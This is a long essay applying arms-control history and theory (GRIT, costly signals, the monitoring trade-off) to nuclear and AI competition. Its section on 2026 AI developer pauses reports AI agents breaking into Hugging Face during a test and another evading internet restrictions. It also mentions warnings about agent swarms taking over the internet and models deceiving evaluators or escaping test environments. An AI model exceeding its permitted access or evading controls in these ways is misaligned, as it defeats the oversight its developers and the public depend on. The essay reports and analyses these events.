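But Trachtenberg goes too far in treating a shared idea of stability as a condition of agreement. Neither the 1922 nor the 1972 treaty was based on one. Rivals have also signed agreements while working against each other elsewhere. Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after he ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The superpowers signed a partial nuclear test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and the INF Treaty while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan.

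The 1972 agreements restrained a hostile Soviet government, but only in the areas they covered. Leonid Brezhnev went on supporting revolutions abroad after he signed SALT I, and the Soviet build-up that followed consisted largely of multiple warheads, which the agreements had left unlimited. Soviet missile defences, however, stayed at the one permitted site around Moscow. Sceptics can fairly discount the INF Treaty as evidence of such restraint, because Gorbachev was already changing Soviet goals.

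Russia and China also have their own idea of stability. In a May 2025 joint statement, reported in ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025), they accused the United States of seeking "absolute strategic security". They said that Golden Dome amounted to denying the link between offensive and defensive weapons on which strategic stability depended. American negotiators had insisted on the same link in 1971.

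Such statements may be propaganda, but they suggest a possible trade. Péczeli notes that President Putin has repeatedly demanded binding limits on missile defence before any further nuclear cuts. She thinks Washington is unlikely to accept limits on the number of interceptors. She describes a smaller step, a treaty proposed by Linton Brooks, a former American nuclear official. Each side would declare where it planned to put interceptors over about ten years and give perhaps three years' notice of any change.

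### The end of New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. When the treaty expired in February 2026, no treaty limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades.

Moscow had offered to keep observing New START's main limits. Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. When the six months ended in August, a source told Kommersant that no such talks were taking place. In late September, the Kremlin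 spokesman said negotiations would take a long time and should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

The Russian offer is some evidence against the claim that Moscow will keep building no matter what Washington does. Péczeli judges that Russia can expand its nuclear forces quickly while the United States struggles to maintain its own, so a freeze might even have restricted Russia more. American officials still had reasons to hesitate, because the offer did not bring back inspections and would have left China free to keep building.

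### China's refusal and the Shenzhen summit

China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Beijing says the two larger powers must make substantial cuts before it accepts any limits. China has never joined a treaty that capped its arsenal, which is growing. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) cites a Pentagon projection of 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade.

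China objects to more than the numbers. Péczeli writes that Chinese officials suspect American talk of strategic stability is a plot to restrict their modernisation and make China more vulnerable. They point out that the United States refuses to acknowledge mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country could retaliate after a nuclear attack by the other. At arms control consultations with China in November 2023, the United States asked for more openness about Chinese forces. China later suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

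President Trump had wanted three-way talks since his first term. On 19 November 2026 he met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen, at the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. They jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their declaration contained no limits or provision for monitoring. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that it also gave no deadline or negotiating format. The rest of the declaration dealt with United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

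Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi proposed a mechanism for communicating in a crisis, but the declaration did not create one. Trump and Xi also discussed guardrails for AI, for which their governments have a separate channel.

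Reagan and Gorbachev had made the same statement about nuclear war in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping prepare the way for the INF Treaty and for START I, the 1991 treaty that cut strategic weapons. But little can be predicted from the statement alone. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all endorsed it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later.

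Russian officials lowered expectations further. The day after the summit, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds for saying that formal nuclear talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026) reported that on 25 November Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said only that diplomats would keep working on the subjects the leaders had discussed and might return to nuclear risks.

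China has so far agreed only to discuss nuclear risks with both countries, but even that is a change, since it refused to join three-way talks during Trump's first term. Trump also went to Shenzhen weeks after Republicans lost control of Congress, the kind of domestic change that Vaynman associates with new agreements.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, and China voluntarily warned other countries before two long-range missile tests over the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious step would be for all three powers to observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably stay below that limit even if it put a missile in every launcher it has, so it would not have to cut anything. The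 limit would also avoid formally giving China the kind of inferior status that the 1922 ratio gave Japan. But a voluntary limit without verification might not last.

In an article summarised in Lebanon24's *تقرير*, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, proposes that the United States and Russia act first. The United States would accept Russia's offer of a freeze, and the two countries would then negotiate down to 1,000 nuclear weapons each, including shorter-range ones. China would avoid further large increases as long as the cuts continued. Its arsenal of about 600 weapons would then be 60 percent of the American total, the same ratio Japan accepted in the 1922 naval treaty.

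Markey's plan responds to China's stated condition, but it would leave the United States with 1,000 weapons against a combined 1,600 in Russia and China. Trachtenberg argues that facing two major nuclear powers at once makes deterrence much harder, because what deters one may not deter the other. The gap in numbers matters little if Jervis was right that extra warheads are useless once a country can retaliate securely, and if enough American weapons would survive an attack by both.

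## How one side's restraint can lead the other to follow

Markey's plan would have the United States and Russia act first and hope that China responds. Such plans are pointless if a rival will build regardless of what other states do. The psychologist Charles Osgood thought a rival's response depended largely on how a state showed restraint, and proposed a method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

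### Osgood's method

Osgood called his method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, and hoped it would run the arms race in reverse. He was trying to get past a stalemate in which each government waits for the other to make concessions. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, and Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), which quotes six of Osgood's rules, describe the steps:

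1. A government publicly announces a policy of reducing tension, and means it.
2. It announces a particular step before taking it, and invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. A specific demand would probably strike a suspicious rival as too much.
3. It takes the step, which should be big enough to notice but too small to endanger its own security.
4. If the rival does nothing, it keeps taking small steps for a considerable time, in different fields and places.
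5. If the rival responds, it takes a somewhat larger step.
6. If the rival does something hostile, it responds firmly enough to show that it has not become weak, but leaves room to continue.

The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports some examples of restraint. The United States might withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early-warning system work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first.

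The fourth step is the most controversial. Two governments that copy each other's last move will keep arming once both have started, so one of them has to hold back without getting anything in return. But a rival can accept every concession and give nothing. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, notes that by 1980 Osgood had expanded his rules to put much more emphasis on protecting the state that moves first. She also cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a rival that returns small favours may still cheat when it has more to gain.

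### What a costly signal reveals

Andrew Kydd's theory of costly signals (*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, 2000) explains when a concession should change a rival's mind. Suppose a state gains 3 if others believe it is trustworthy. An act of restraint, such as giving up tanks suited to invasion, takes 1 from a trustworthy state and 5 from an aggressive state, because the aggressive state planned to use the tanks. The trustworthy state gains 2 overall, while the aggressive state would lose 2. Only the trustworthy state will give up the tanks, so an observer who sees this learns which kind of state it faces.

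Other concessions reveal nothing, as the table shows.

| Cost to a trustworthy state | Cost to an aggressive state | Who makes the concession |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Only the trustworthy state |
| 1 | 2 | Both, because it is cheap |
| 4 | 8 | Neither, because it is too expensive |

Real signals are rarely this clear. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is trustworthy, and that all trustworthy states would make a certain concession but a quarter of aggressive ones would also make it as a bluff. After seeing the concession, the observer should raise its estimate to about 63%, above the 50% at which restraint became worthwhile in the Stag Hunt.

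Sceptics doubt that governments can find concessions of the right size, because a frightened state will not risk a large one and an aggressive state can make a small one just to appear trustworthy. Kydd's answer is to begin with small stakes. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes his model as a game with two rounds, in which both sides choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. A trustworthy state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, and for an aggressive state these payoffs are reversed. Either kind gets −1 if it cooperates alone and 0 if neither cooperates. The model multiplies the first-round payoffs by α, which sets the stakes relative to the second round.

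Let *t* be the probability that the other side is trustworthy, and suppose it is less than one half. With these payoffs, cooperation in the first round separates trustworthy states from aggressive ones when

2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

If α is too low, an aggressive state gains by cooperating at first and cheating later. If it is too high, even a trustworthy state finds the first round too dangerous. When *t* is 20%, the stakes of the first round must be between 40% and 67% of those of the second. When *t* is 10%, the range is only 20% to 25%. Some first step will therefore work however little the two sides trust each other, but with less trust it must be smaller and its size must fall within a narrower range.

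Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory. Players cooperated most when the first stakes were intermediate, as the model predicted, but they cooperated much less than it implied. Many pairs of trustworthy players still ended up competing, and low initial trust made cooperation harder. Governments also have to guess each other's payoffs.

### Kennedy's test pledge in 1963

By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had been arguing about a nuclear test ban for years. Their informal pause in testing had ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed, and in 1962 there were a record 178 tests worldwide. The two governments could not agree on inspections. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003), Khrushchev offered at most two or three and Washington wanted more.

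In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced talks in Moscow on a test ban and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet Union stopped jamming Voice of America so that its citizens could hear the speech, and printed it in full. On 2 July Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests and therefore needed no inspectors. That month, negotiators took ten days to finish the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

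Over the following months both governments announced cuts in military spending, in the production of material for nuclear weapons and in their forces in Central Europe. They consulted informally beforehand but did not negotiate the details or verify the cuts. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

The sequence resembles GRIT, but it is unclear whether Kennedy had it in mind. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) states that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood's evidence, from Kennedy's papers, is that a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had sent him a copy. Kennedy's national security adviser, Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

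Kennedy's promise also required the United States to give up little, because it could keep testing underground. Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for the treaty by assuring them of an aggressive programme of underground tests. An American government with hostile plans could have made the same promise, so Kennedy's should not have reassured Khrushchev much.

Khrushchev had his own reasons to agree. He had accepted the Moscow talks before the speech, and both governments had wanted to reduce tension since the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev's main concern was his quarrel with China. Harriman's telegram of 18 July suggested that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign to isolate China, according to the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*. Still, the Office's *328. Editorial Note* reports that Khrushchev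 told Harriman the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. The speech probably helped the two governments reach an agreement both already wanted, and each stopped atmospheric tests on condition that the other did.

The exchange slowed that autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, attributed this to the exchange's success, because Moscow had begun to offer initiatives of its own and Washington had to match them or spoil the new mood. West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching.

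### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

Gorbachev's experience was less encouraging at first. The dispute he inherited began when the Soviet Union deployed SS-20 missiles that could reach all of Western Europe. New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts* describes how NATO decided in 1979 to respond by deploying American missiles there. The first arrived in late 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. There was also a war scare that year. In March 1983, President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence that would rely partly on weapons in space.

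Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August. He invited the United States to do the same and extended his moratorium several times, but the United States kept testing. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) shows that many American officials dismissed the proposal as propaganda, although President Reagan liked it. That June the Soviet Union offered to cut conventional weapons in Europe by 25%, but according to Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, it received no response.

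Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986 and nearly agreed on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev would accept the cuts only if the United States kept SDI research in the laboratory, and Reagan refused. In a directive after the summit (Office of the Historian, *215. National Security Decision Directive 260*), Reagan said the two had narrowed their differences substantially, but complained that Moscow had tied every kind of nuclear arms control into one package meant to kill SDI.

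According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Henry Kissinger and other American visitors told Akhromeyev early in 1987 that the package made further progress impossible. At a Politburo meeting on 26 February, Andrei Gromyko suggested removing the SS-20s from the package. He admitted that this would be a step backwards, according to the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests the same day, and two days later Gorbachev publicly offered a separate agreement on the missiles in Europe.

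Gorbachev later agreed to destroy a new shorter-range missile, the Oka, as well. By 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, and inspectors from each country had watched the other destroy its missiles.

### Why Gorbachev changed his position

Gorbachev could drop the link to SDI more easily if SDI was not dangerous. His main adviser on this, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, had concluded from earlier research that Reagan's idea could not work. According to *How Gorbachev and Velikhov slowed the nuclear arms race* (Physics Today, 2009), Velikhov urged Gorbachev in 1985 not to build a Soviet version and recommended an "asymmetrical" response. Decoys and extra warheads, for example, would cost far less than the defences needed to stop them. Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, publicly made a similar case in February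 1987 and called for a separate agreement on missiles.

Velikhov gave his advice more than a year before Reykjavik, where Gorbachev still insisted on limiting SDI. The advice made the later concession safer, but it does not explain why Gorbachev made it when he did.

Many Americans attribute the concession to pressure. They have a good case on the missiles themselves, since Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles, and Moscow rejected the idea until the United States had missiles in Europe to trade. The case that SDI helped is weaker. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* examines official Soviet documents and finds that SDI worried Soviet leaders but was not decisive in advancing the negotiations. An earlier version, Podvig (2013), concludes that SDI "seriously complicated" arms control. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief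 scientist, has always believed that it played some part in ending the Cold War, according to Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

Economic weakness gave Gorbachev a strong reason to want lower military spending. But the Soviet economy was already weak in 1983, when his predecessors responded to the American missiles by leaving the talks. By 1987 the leadership had changed, and so had its beliefs about the United States. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) describes the end of the Cold War as a story of growing trust between the two sides. Pressure and economic trouble may explain why a Soviet leader would want a deal, but Gorbachev's beliefs better explain why he accepted unequal cuts. All these causes were present at once, so historians cannot say how he would have acted if any one of them had been absent.

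Gorbachev's concessions also changed American opinions. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but when reporters in Moscow asked him about the phrase in 1988, after the INF Treaty, he said he had been talking about another era. That December, Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would hardly have given up those forces, though it could have paused testing with little effect on its plans. Kydd uses Gorbachev's policies as a case for his theory.

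### The withdrawals of 1991

The United States moved first in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that it would bring home nearly all its tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield) and destroy most of them. He also removed nuclear weapons from surface ships and took strategic bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Bunn describes the result as the fastest nuclear reductions ever.

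Both leaders had reasons to hurry that had little to do with reassuring each other. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and nobody knew who would control thousands of Soviet warheads if the country broke up. By then, American nuclear artillery in Germany could mainly reach countries that were no longer enemies. Bush therefore gave up little by withdrawing it, and the withdrawal gave Gorbachev political cover to secure his own weapons. The initiatives were fast partly because they included no inspections. When American officials later claimed that Russia had not kept all its promises, the two countries had no agreed way to settle the matter.

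### When restraint fails

In 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites and scatter debris. Dozens of countries had joined the pledge by 2023, but Russia and China had not. The United States has more satellites to lose than any other country, so it had good reason to make the pledge whether or not others followed, and the pledge therefore revealed little about American intentions. A rival can also exploit restraint. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and secretly expanded its programme.

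Reciprocal restraint can also end after working for decades, as it did with the INF Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned, which Russia denied. China, which had never joined, was building large numbers of such missiles. The Trump administration withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019.

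President Putin then proposed that neither side deploy these missiles in Europe. NATO refused because it believed Russia had already deployed the missile that caused the dispute. By Kydd's reasoning, the offer risked too little to be convincing, since Russia could have kept an advantage while NATO held back. Russia announced in August 2025 that it no longer felt bound by its own moratorium.

### Pauses by AI developers in 2026

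AI companies have recently slowed some of their own work. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent evaded internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

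On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI research. He warned that without one, swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He also proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. They would have the same access as employees while a model was in training and could check whether it had crossed agreed danger thresholds, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

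Neither government welcomed the essay. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported that President Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and vicious competition would disrupt AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook.

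The rest of Amodei's proposal helps explain the Chinese response. He wrote that a slowdown would need China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that Amodei repeated his call to deny China chips and also asked Washington to restrict Chinese access to data centres abroad. Two months later the Commerce Department restricted that access. China therefore saw the American government act on the part of the plan meant to hold China back, while the president rejected the part that would have slowed American companies.

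The pauses set the companies back, but only slightly compared with the seven-month American lead that Epoch AI estimated. The loss was small enough to satisfy Osgood's rule about security. But the companies paused in response to accidents and did not offer the pauses to China as a first step. Outsiders also had to take the companies' word that training had stopped. Embedded evaluators could make a future pause easier to believe if foreign governments trusted the evaluators.

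The clearest case of reciprocation so far is OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic, and both companies are American. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, reads Guo's statement as a reply to Amodei's framing. On that reading, the statement does not show what Beijing thinks of any particular way of slowing down. Chinese regulators' guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, lists some of the same dangers, including models that deceive their evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is not binding and gives outside evaluators no right to ongoing access. Beijing could respond to an American slowdown by making some of that guidance compulsory, but Washington has not yet offered to slow down.

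## Why inspection both enables agreements and blocks them

The third premise of the necessity argument is that checking a promise not to build a weapon always has unacceptable drawbacks. Paying inspectors to visit a rival's every laboratory, factory and barracks would cost far less than an arms race, but governments usually refuse to let them in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments refuse because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating also see other things, such as a base's defences or how little ammunition it holds, which the rival can exploit in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

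Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating, which many earlier theories emphasized, only partly explains why arms control is rare. They argue that a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in, so a theory also has to explain why it refuses.

### A model of monitoring

Two states, A and B, bargain over a prize worth 1 in each period. B may try to build a weapon, and A tries to find out whether it is. In each period A either offers B a share of the prize or resorts to conflict, which in this model includes sanctions and arms races as well as war. Once B has the weapon, it can demand a larger share. Without an agreement, B therefore tries to build it, and A may prefer conflict to letting B succeed. An agreement avoids both the weapons program and the conflict. A offers B a more generous share, B does not build, and the deal ends if A catches B cheating.

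Suppose at first that B admits no inspectors, so A relies on its own satellites, spies and intercepted messages. The table defines the quantities that matter and gives each an illustrative value.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period | 0.95 |
| k | Cost to B of trying to build the weapon for one period | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that one period's attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
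| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded | To be found |
| W | B's value from conflict once it has the weapon | 14 |
| V | B's value if the deal ends before it has the weapon | 6 |
| S | What the two sides together gain from keeping the deal | 2 |

W and V are totals over the whole future, in which the prize is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 20. If the deal ends in conflict, A gets 12 and B gets 6. Conflict destroys the remaining 2, which is S. A deal without inspectors is possible if and only if

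δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the discounted expected advantage from the weapon minus the cost of trying, or 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.1 = 0.66. The left-hand side is the most that B can lose by trying. A can offer B at most S as a reward for complying, and B forfeits the reward if the attempt succeeds and everyone sees the weapon, or if it fails and A detects it. With these numbers the left-hand side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so τ, A's chance of detecting cheating in each period, must be at least 27.5% for the deal to hold. At 10% the left-hand side is 0.36 and the deal fails, while at 30% it is 0.70 and the deal holds.

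A cheat who keeps trying would get the weapon undetected about 53% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. A must detect a much larger share of attempts when the weapon is more decisive or quicker to build. If W is 18 instead of 14, A must detect 50% of attempts. If W stays at 14 but λ doubles to 0.2, A must detect 68%.

Inspectors can catch cheating that a state's own instruments would miss. Suppose A's instruments detect 10% of B's attempts to cheat, and inspectors would raise this to 40%. If the inspectors learned only whether B was complying, the deal would hold. Coe and Vaynman prove that when monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, some level of it will support a deal however great the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, A would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal.

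Inspection becomes a problem when inspectors learn something that helps A in a conflict. A will then keep the deal only if it gives A at least as much as A could win by exploiting that knowledge. B can abandon the deal too, by expelling the inspectors and starting to build. In the example, that option is worth about 6.7 to B, so a deal can leave A no more than 13.3 of the 20.

| What inspectors learn | A's and B's values from conflict | Detection needed | Outcome if inspectors detect 40% |
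|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether B complies | 12 and 6 | 27.5% | Deal holds |
| Secrets that shift 1 from B to A | 13 and 5 | 33% | Deal holds |
| Secrets that shift 2 from B to A | 14 and 4 | 39% | Deal fails because A gains more from conflict |

In the last row, the deal would fail even if the inspectors caught every violation. B can foresee this, so it will not let the inspectors in, and without them A cannot detect enough cheating to trust B.

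The severity of the trade-off depends on how closely inspectors have to look and what other secrets they would find. A ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning that material into weapons could require visits to many military bases, because the work takes little space and resembles ordinary explosives testing. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran therefore provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, as Coe and Vaynman point out, not of any base where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have rejected a stricter deal, since inspectors at its bases could also have found targets for an American attack.

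### Iraq's inspectors and American spies

To test the model, Coe and Vaynman searched official papers, memoirs and earlier histories for evidence of what governments thought they could detect on their own and what they feared inspectors would learn. They chose three rivalries that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the cases important, but it does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

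The first case is Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Arms Control Association explains that the burden of proof was on Iraq, which had to declare its programmes to the International Atomic Energy Agency and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM. After inspectors had checked the declarations, the Security Council would decide whether to lift sanctions. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons that summer. But it kept hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

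Inspectors most needed to visit the places Saddam relied on for his safety. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, and the security office that hid the weapons programmes also protected him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman take much of this evidence from another scholar's research and add their own argument that the United States could not have monitored Iraq well enough from outside.

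Saddam had good reason to worry, because the United States was encouraging coups against him. Former inspectors told the *Los Angeles Times* that undercover American agents working with UN teams had planted a listening device in Baghdad in 1998. The device sent Saddam's telephone calls, hidden in other UN data, to the National Security Agency (Los Angeles Times' *Spies’ Role Debated in U.N. Inspections of Iraq* (2002)). The Clinton administration confirmed that it had intercepted the Iraqi security services' coded radio messages. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes press reports of another operation, unrelated to weapons, that the Americans kept secret from UNSCOM.

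Even the cooperation that UNSCOM knew about gave the United States more information than the inspectors needed. The Arms Control Association reported that American officials passed on the intercepts about weapons and kept the rest. The officials blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its regime. A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. UNSCOM could not do this once one of its members was using it to spy.

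Saddam may have had other motives for obstructing the inspectors. According to the National Security Archive (2013), he told the FBI after his capture that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran uncertain about them. The captured recordings are probably better evidence, since he did not expect Americans to hear them. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers an explanation that is harder to dismiss, which is that Iraqi leaders saw that further disclosures were unlikely to end the sanctions and that denial would not end them either, and they had trouble controlling their own subordinates. Her account better explains why officials still acted as if they had something to hide after August 1995, when Saddam ordered them to cooperate fully.

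American analysts mostly overlooked such motives and took obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. An internal CIA review in 2006, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, faulted them for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war of 2003 would not have happened. The claim about the war depends on why the United States invaded. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into those who think the Bush administration acted mainly against Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Proof of disarmament might have satisfied an administration concerned mainly with weapons and terrorism, but not one seeking dominance.

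### Britain and France between the wars

The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s because spies and newspapers could count them, but they never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription gave countries trained men they could quickly recall. *Dual Use Deception* concludes from such cases that limits on military equipment that resembles civilian equipment need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections.

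France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker, but Britain refused. In 1932 the Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that Britain could accept this only while other countries did not know. The following year the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty to help France if Germany attacked, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little the promise was worth.

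These documents are good evidence because officials wrote them for each other and had no reason to invent a respectable excuse. They do not fit the model perfectly, because Britain wanted to hide its weakness from a friend as well as from possible enemies, and the danger with a friend was losing its confidence, not being attacked. Inspections were also only one obstacle. Germany demanded military equality with France, and Hitler left the world disarmament conference in October 1933.

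Coe and Vaynman say that inspections could have worked, because British and French officials believed that Allied inspectors had successfully monitored Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. But in the later 1920s the German army was training pilots and testing tanks in the Soviet Union, where no Allied inspector could go.

### What satellites could count

Both superpowers recognised the trade-off early. In a 1951 estimate, CIA analysts warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. When they weighed which side would gain more, they thought the Soviet Union would learn a great deal about American atomic research, while the United States would learn more about general conditions in a closed country. A Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations raised the same problem in 1959. That year the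 Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to lose, which suggests it did not object to inspectors on principle.

The superpowers mostly avoided the trade-off by relying on national technical means, a state's own instruments for watching another from outside its territory. These included satellites, radars, seismometers and ships that picked up signals from missile tests. The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement of 1972 each had an article committing both sides to use such instruments, not to interfere with the other's, and not to obstruct them through deliberate concealment. Neither agreement mentioned satellites, and the United States did not publicly admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978.

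Satellites photograph the same bases whether or not two countries have a treaty. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) explains that agreements relying on satellites therefore create no new danger to either side. But such agreements can cover only what satellites can see. The Interim Agreement limited launchers and not missiles because satellites could see a silo, which took many months to build and stayed in place, but not a spare missile stored in a warehouse.

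In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman compare the Interim Agreement with a 1964 American proposal to freeze missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. The proposal required each side to admit the other's inspectors to its territory. Moscow refused, and American officials privately concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors in certain American plants either. Coe and Vaynman attribute the Interim Agreement's later success to the launch of spy satellites.

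The comparison is weaker than it looks. The appendix dates the agreement to 1979, which makes the interval fifteen years instead of eight. American satellites had also been photographing the Soviet Union since August 1960, though their pictures later became sharper and more frequent. But according to the appendix, a freeze in 1964 would have left Moscow with fewer weapons, whereas by 1972 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Satellites became good enough to check a deal at about the time Soviet leaders came to want one.

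### How START I protected secrets

By the late 1980s the Soviet Union had missiles that moved on trucks and trains, which satellites could easily lose track of, and both sides had put several warheads on many missiles. An agreement that covered these weapons needed inspectors. Inspections under the INF Treaty of 1987 already offered a model for protecting secrets. They used a sensor at a factory gate that could tell banned missiles from permitted ones and revealed little else.

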